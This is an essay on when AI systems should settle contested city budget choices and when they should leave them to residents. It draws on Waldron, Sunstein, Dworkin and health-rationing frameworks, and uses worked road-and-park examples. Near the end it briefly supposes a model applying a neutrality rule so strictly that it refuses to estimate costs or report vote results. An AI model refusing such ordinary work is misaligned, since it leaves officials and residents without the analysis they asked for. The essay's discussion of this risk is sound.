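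### The case for resolving

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the phrase "circumstances of politics" for two facts about modern societies. As Latham-Gambi explains in *The Circumstances of Politics*, people feel the need for a common decision, and they disagree about what it should be. The town with $300,000 left can't spend the same money on both the footbridge for some residents and paving for others, and it has to choose before the budget is due.

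After a missed deadline, spending usually continues much as it did last year, so delay favours whoever did well then. A US commission writing guidelines for criminal sentences similarly relied on past practice instead of working out from scratch what each crime deserved. Justice Stephen Breyer, quoted in Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), said the commission couldn't settle that question because "there are such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

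People in charge are biased too. *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* (Badano, 2017) discusses the agencies that decide which treatments a health service will pay for. When their members balance values by intuition, they can't fully explain why one consideration outweighed another, so habit and vested interests can determine the decision unnoticed. Drug companies lobby these agencies hard. If an AI system applied the same published weights to every proposal, residents could at least inspect those weights.

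Leaving a disagreement to people also takes time. Voorhoeve, Dale and Gopinathan's *Précis of the Report Open and Inclusive*, which summarises a 2023 World Bank report on fair decisions about health spending, describes South Africa's public consultation on a sugar tax. The Treasury answered every submission point by point, which required substantial resources. Doing the same for 1,100 budget ideas would leave a small city little time for other work.

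These are good arguments against endless discussion, but weaker arguments for AI than they seem. A council vote or a published counting rule can meet a deadline as well as an AI system can. Badano's complaint about hidden weighing also applies to an LLM that weighs roads against parks in prose, because nobody can check which considerations determined its answer. Publishing the weights would remedy this, whether people or an AI system set them.

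### The case for deferring

Well-informed, fair-minded people rank needs differently. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) describes how some countries set up national commissions to find principles for rationing health care, but the principles proved too general and unclear in practice. People disagree about how much priority to give the worst off and whether small benefits to many can outweigh a large benefit to a few.

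Residents who must live with a decision also have a claim to a say in it. Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, argues that when people disagree about something that needs a common decision, everyone has the right to help settle it on equal terms. Waldron is arguing against letting judges strike down laws. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defends that power, but even he accepts part of Waldron's point. Dworkin imagines experts who could overrule a legislature and always chose fairer income taxes. People would still have lost some self-government, and the fairer taxes would not cancel that loss. An AI system that always drew up a fairer budget would be in much the same position as these experts.

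This loss of self-government still has to be weighed against a better result. Many people would accept it if an AI-written budget saved infants' lives. People may also lose little say. In Cambridge, about one in ten residents voted, so leaving a question to "the people" can mean leaving it to a small minority.

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that equal votes are not enough, and that people who make binding decisions also owe those affected a public justification based on reasons that others can accept. This may be too demanding as a strict test of legitimacy. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, seems legitimate even though the process that produced it did not look much like an exchange of such reasons. A city can aim for that kind of exchange without treating every budget that falls short as illegitimate.

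### Agreeing on projects without agreeing on principles

People can often make a decision without settling their deepest disagreements. Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people agree on a result, and on modest reasons for it, but not on the theory behind it. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think we have duties to nature. Others care about stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine. All of them can support the same law. Similarly, parents who worry about children crossing on wet stones and shopkeepers who want customers from across the water can both vote for a footbridge.

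People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein notes that legislators have often set up agencies by agreeing only that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable". The hard choices then fall to officials who had no part in the agreement. If an LLM got residents to endorse "safe streets and fair shares" and then wrote a budget to match, it would be making the contested decision itself, but residents would appear to have agreed to it. An AI looking for common ground on a budget should therefore look for specific projects that people support, whatever their reasons.

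Such agreements give little guidance for the next case. For example, the parents and the shopkeepers might disagree about whether to spend money on lighting the bridge at night.

People who can't agree even on projects may still agree on how to decide. *Does accountability for reasonableness work* explains that Norman Daniels and James Sabin based their framework for health spending, accountability for reasonableness, on the premise that agreeing on a fair process is easier than agreeing on principles. The framework requires decision-makers to publish their decisions and reasons. People willing to justify their own claims must be able to accept those reasons as relevant. People must also be able to challenge a decision, and someone must enforce the other conditions.

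The requirement that reasons be relevant excludes very little. Badano describes how NICE, the British agency that recommends treatments for the National Health Service, adopted the framework and gradually added considerations to weigh against cost-effectiveness. These included disease severity, innovation, end-of-life care, and priority for children and disadvantaged groups. The framework allows all of these but doesn't specify how much each should count.

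Daniels also points out a gap in the evidence. A study of hospital technology committees in the same issue of the journal found that they gave the right kind of reasons, but the committees did not have to compare very different benefits for different patients within a fixed budget. Contested public spending requires such comparisons.

### Is the dispute about facts or values?

The simplest test would be to leave factual questions to AI and questions about values to people. Voorhoeve and colleagues report that governments involve the public more often in choosing the values behind a health insurance system than in technical decisions made within those values, a pattern the researchers think is appropriate. For technical decisions, they put more weight on transparency and publishing reasons.

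But a correct calculation can contain a value judgement. Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. Suppose one treatment gives a single patient ten extra years in full health, and another, at the same price, gives 30 patients six extra months each. The second adds up to 15 years, so it is more cost-effective by this measure. Badano objects to requiring one person to give up so much for the sake of a group, so whoever decided to add up the benefits has already taken a side in a moral disagreement.

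An AI system does a similar calculation when it ranks projects by the number of residents they would serve. That number may be useful, but it doesn't show how the benefits are spread, so the system should show people that as well.

Some factual questions also need a human decision because the evidence is poor. If honest estimates of the footbridge's cost range from $200,000 to $350,000 and the town has $300,000, someone has to decide how much risk of running out of money to accept.

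### Would another defensible rule change the answer?

A computer can easily run this test by applying each counting rule the city considers defensible to the same ballots and comparing the results. Projects that win under every rule form a common core, and the city leaves the remaining choice to people.

In the road and park example, the greedy rule and Equal Shares both fund the same three roads, which cost 60 of the budget of 100. An assistant can report those roads as common ground and let people decide how to spend the remaining 40, which buys two more roads under the greedy rule or two parks under Equal Shares. People who believe in majority rule and people who believe in proportional shares can accept the three roads for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes.

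Residents still disagree, even though the rules overlap here. The 40 park supporters approved no roads. They may accept that the majority is entitled to three, but it would be false to report that everyone wants those roads.

The ballots also don't show which three roads to build, because all five have the same cost and the same 60 supporters. If the roads are in different neighbourhoods, choosing between them could cause the fiercest dispute in the budget. The city would need either to choose a tie-breaking method before the vote, such as drawing lots, or to leave this decision to people too.

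Low turnout can make a budget look less contested than it is, because some of the people who disagree don't vote. When 20 of the park supporters stay home, for example, the common core grows to four roads and only 20 is left in dispute.

The core also depends on which rules the city compares. Suppose all the roads are in the north and both parks are in the south, and the city adds a rule that splits the money equally between the two districts. Each district gets 50, enough for two projects with 10 left over. The three rules now agree on only two roads, and 60 is in dispute.

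Used alone, the test misses some real disputes. If the footbridge and the paving each cost the full $300,000, both rules choose whichever one the majority wants, so the test would leave nothing for people to decide, even though the town is deeply divided about whose need comes first. The test can also flag choices that are barely disputed. In Helenka, Equal Shares and a greedy count by votes would have picked different projects, but few residents would have needed a debate to choose the project with 403 supporters over the one with 11.

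### Does the same group keep losing?

A resident can accept one loss more easily than ten in a row. Dworkin argues that majority decisions bind a person only if the community takes that person's interests seriously as well as giving them a vote. Someone whose interests it ignores can hardly be expected to regard its decisions as legitimate. A long run of losses might be a sign that the community is ignoring a resident's interests, and it is easy to measure if the city keeps records of what each neighbourhood asked for and received.

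A losing streak is a good reason for people to look at the case, but it doesn't prove unfairness. A group with a 40 per cent chance of winning each year would lose five years running about 8 per cent of the time. In a city with a dozen such groups, at least one would probably have that record through bad luck. A group might also lose because its proposals cost too much or failed a safety check. The record also depends heavily on how the city draws the groups, since the south side as a whole may be doing well while its tenants get nothing.

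If an AI leaves a disagreement to people, that won't help a permanent minority when the same majority decides. If 60 per cent of voters always want roads, another vote will fund more roads. To help the minority, the city would need a different procedure, such as taking turns, reserving part of the fund, or negotiating with representatives from both sides.

AI would not necessarily be fairer to that minority either. Waldron replies to Dworkin that if a majority holds a minority in contempt, decisions by a court or a monarch lose their legitimacy too, because the same divisions affect who becomes a judge and how judges think. A city that ignores the south side would also choose the AI system, write its instructions and supply its records.

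### Can the city undo the decision?

If an AI system recommends benches in the wrong place, the city can move them next year, but reversing the opening of a new school is harder. It therefore seems sensible to let AI resolve small, reversible questions and leave the others to people. The city would also learn how good the recommendations are while mistakes are still easy to correct. Voorhoeve and colleagues' seven criteria for a fair process include revisability, meaning that people can challenge a decision and reopen it when there are good grounds.

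Cities often leave reversible decisions in place. Next year's budget usually starts from this year's, so a small annual grant that an AI system proposed could run for a decade without anyone choosing it again. A hundred small decisions can also add up to a large shift of money from one district to another. An end date on each decision would help, because the decision would lapse unless someone renewed it.

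Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A child may fall on the stepping stones while the town debates the bridge, and broken paving costs more to repair each winter. The test should therefore compare the irreversible harm from acting with the irreversible harm from waiting.

### Will anyone answerable decide?

Leaving a disagreement to people is useful only if someone takes it up. In Mexico City, by the time residents of La Guadalupe learned that their second choice was impossible, the deadline for making a third had passed. An assistant that sent a dispute back "to the community" without naming who would act or when could leave residents in the same position. A named official or council can explain a decision, and residents can challenge it in court or vote the decision-makers out.

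Choosing the right body to consult takes local knowledge. When officials in The Gambia consulted on a new national health insurance scheme, they inadvertently invited the council that regulates nurses and midwives instead of the association that represents them. An AI system could make the same mistake just as easily, since the two bodies have similar names.

But an answerable body can still be unfair or unwilling to listen. Reformers in Ukraine were reluctant to talk to the leaders of medical associations because they didn't trust those leaders to take part in good faith. Officials also have reasons to avoid hard choices. If the AI system resolved every question that no answerable body had taken up, a council could escape blame for an unpopular cut by failing to meet. When a decision-maker is missing, the city should fix that before the vote rather than let AI decide.

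If a city left a dispute to people whenever it found a concern under any of the five tests, it would leave them nearly everything, because almost every spending choice involves values. People have limited time, so the city would do better to give them a few disputes each year, starting with those that involve the most money or the longest commitments. It could settle the rest by a published rule, with a right of appeal.

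### What a handover would contain

For the roads and parks, the handover could fit on one page. It would start with the agreed facts, such as the budget and each project's cost and vote count. It would then list the three roads that both rules fund and show the result of each possible use of the remaining 40.

| Use of the last 40 | Approved projects each road supporter gets in total | Approved projects each park supporter gets in total | Rule behind it |
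|---|---|---|---|
| Two more roads | 5 | 0 | Greedy rule |
| Two parks | 3 | 2 | Equal Shares |
| One road and one park | 4 | 1 | Neither |

Neither rule produces the last option, although it looks like a neutral compromise. Park supporters would get one project, when their proportional share of the budget would pay for two. Residents are free to agree to that, but an assistant that recommended it as the balanced answer would be adding its own view of fairness to the two already in dispute.

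Each side's main reasons would appear below the table, in residents' own words where possible, along with any important gap in the evidence, such as low voter turnout. The page would end by stating who will decide, when, and what happens if they miss that date. For example, the budget committee might vote at a public meeting on 14 May, and any money it fails to allocate would stay in the fund for next year.

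After the meeting, the committee would publish its reasons and explain how residents can appeal, as Daniels and Sabin's conditions require. Its membership also matters. Daniels reports that the one lay member of a heart treatment committee was less effective than the three lay members of a cancer committee. Two committees are weak evidence, but a city can easily appoint three residents instead of one.

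Preparing such a page requires no weighing that residents can't see. A program can calculate the table, and residents can check every number in it. An LLM is more useful for finding and summarising the reasons. The main risk there is that it leaves some out.

### Who decides what is contested?

Critics can object that deferring to people still involves value judgements, because someone has to decide which questions count as contested. Every test above requires such judgements. The city chooses which rules are defensible, which groups to track and how long a commitment has to last before it counts as hard to undo. If an assistant makes these choices, it controls the agenda while appearing to defer.

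Falling back on a fair process doesn't remove the problem either, because people also reasonably disagree about what makes a procedure fair. *The ethical canary*, a paper on setting health priorities, makes this point and adds that a procedure some people think unfair may lose its legitimacy. In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2012) recounts a similar argument by Waldron against the political theorist Charles Beitz. Waldron argues that a procedure containing a standard for what counts as a respectful outcome favours one disputed view of respect over others. He suspects that majority decision is the only procedure that avoids this, but doubts anyone can prove it.

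By that argument, Equal Shares favors one side, because it builds proportional outcomes into the count. But the greedy rule isn't neutral either, because nobody votes yes or no on its final list and the city still has to decide whether to rank projects by votes or by votes per unit of cost.

A city could instead hold an ordinary majority vote on which counting rule to use. To the objection that using one procedure to choose among procedures is circular, Waldron replies that people need some way to decide, and that they can use the existing procedure without declaring it the best. Residents would do best to hold that vote before anyone has proposed a project, when few people know which rule would favour them.

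Waldron acknowledges a limit to this answer. A vote among men can't legitimately settle whether women may vote, and handing the question to a court or a king doesn't solve that problem. Similarly, a city procedure that excludes non-citizens is a poor way to decide whether they should vote on the budget.

Residents can also help decide directly what is contested. A city could publish lists of the questions AI has resolved and the questions it has left to people, and let a set number of residents move a question from AI to people. Choosing that number would be a judgement, and well-organised groups would reach it more easily. But people could see that judgement and change it, which they could not do if a model treated a dispute as settled without telling anyone.

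### Will people just follow the default?

The second objection is that people may accept whatever the system shows them. If a busy committee receives a page with one option at the top, labelled "recommended", leaving the decision to the committee may change little. Enríquez and colleagues advise offering several options, because a single recommendation can anchor people's judgement. The advice is reasonable, but they don't test it, and a list of options can also steer people. In the Brazilian vote, projects near the top of the ballot did slightly better. In the charity experiment, an AI facilitator seems to have shifted money by repeating one person's unusual proposal.

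People may also fail to notice bias that suits them. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which participants judged a chatbot unbiased when it agreed with them and biased when it disagreed, although the two chatbots were equally biased in opposite directions. A council that favours roads might therefore see nothing wrong with a page that makes the parks sound like a luxury. The city could ask supporters of each side to check the page before the committee sees it.

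It could also vary the order of the options between copies and have committee members write down their reasons before they vote. Fulay and colleagues built a tool that prompts users to open three profiles from across the range of opinion before they continue. A committee's page could likewise require members to read each side's reasons. Fulay and colleagues did not measure the effect of this prompt separately, and people can click through a page without reading it.

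The rule for what happens if nobody decides is another default, and probably the most powerful one. If the greedy rule applies whenever the committee misses its deadline, road supporters can win by stalling. If last year's spending continues, whoever benefited last year can do the same. Holding the last 40 for the next round gives neither side an immediate gain from delay, so both have a reason to settle. This would be a bad choice for urgent repairs, and it only works if officials can't take the unspent money back.

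Volunteers who face 20 disputes in an evening may need advice, and a default recommendation from an AI system can help if it states the rule behind it and if members regularly overturn such recommendations. If a committee accepted every recommendation for three years, the city should suspect that the AI system was making the decisions.

### Would a general rule on political neutrality cover a budget?

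AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave. A general rule requiring neutrality on contested political questions might lead a model to leave a city's spending disputes to people without further guidance from the city. That would depend on how broadly the rule defined a political question.

A rule about parties, candidates and famous controversies such as abortion could easily miss the disagreement over roads and parks, because no party is involved and a request for a list of projects looks like ordinary office work. A rule that covered every question on which reasonable people disagree would cover the last 40, but a model that applied it too strictly might refuse to estimate costs or to report that both counting rules fund three roads. No general rule could specify which counting rules this city considers defensible, or which committee meets on 14 May.

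A city should therefore read the current rules for the model it plans to use and also write its own instructions. These would list the counting rules to compare and the kinds of dispute the model should hand over, and to which body.

The city could then test the model by giving it the same ballots many times with differently worded requests, including one for just "a balanced budget". If some answers were finished lists that didn't mention how the choice of rule decides the last 40, the instructions would have failed. Staff should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, because a new version may treat the same request differently.
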